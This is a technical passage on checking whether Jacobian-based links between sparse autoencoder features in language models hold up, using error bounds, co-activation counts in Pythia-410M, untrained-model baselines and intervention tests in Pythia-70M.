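A claim that the input feature drives the output feature should first survive a change of realistic size. In the clearest example, the input feature reaches 19.4 and the output feature 6.2. If both peaks occur at the same token, the Jacobian predicts that removing the input feature would lower the output feature by 0.40 × 19.4 = 7.7, which is more than its whole activation. The prediction must therefore be wrong in size, although it may be right that the output feature would switch off. In general, the relative error should shrink in proportion to the step. Li proves that the error in a feature's score is at most

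‖e‖ L ‖v‖² / 2

where v is the change to the input, e is the feature's encoder row and L limits how fast the Jacobian changes along the step.

In Li's test on a fast graphics card, rerunning the block to get the exact effects of 48 separate interventions took 2.9 milliseconds, while predicting them all from derivatives took 10.3 milliseconds. For a few interventions, there is little reason to rely on the Jacobian alone. The Jacobian becomes useful for narrowing thousands of possible connections to a short list.

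The connection should also hold across texts. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the median pair of features was active together only six times in the first 10,000 documents of a large web dataset, while the average was 119. Most Jacobian entries therefore rest on very few examples, and a typical entry's size varied by roughly 30 per cent between examples. The texts should include some where the input feature is active for a different reason, since these are most likely to distinguish two functions with the same Jacobian.

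A third comparison is with the same architecture before training, because the architecture alone can produce striking patterns, such as the near-symmetry and complex eigenvalues of random blocks. The untrained model's Jacobians should first be scaled to the same overall size as the trained model's, so that a difference in magnitude isn't mistaken for a difference in structure.

The last check is to change the direction while the model runs and see whether the model's output changes as the claim implies. A random direction of the same length is a useful control. How we make the change also matters. Li tested predicted feature activations by writing them back into Pythia-70M and measuring the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. Over 4,893 interventions, the more accurate predictions gave a larger average error on this test (0.285) than the less accurate ones (0.146)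 or predicting no change (0.237).

The features that entered and left the selection caused this. When decoded back into the residual stream, they produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real one. In the unmodified model, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct cancels the excess. An experimenter can avoid the problem by adding or removing the direction directly in the residual stream and letting the rest of the model run normally.
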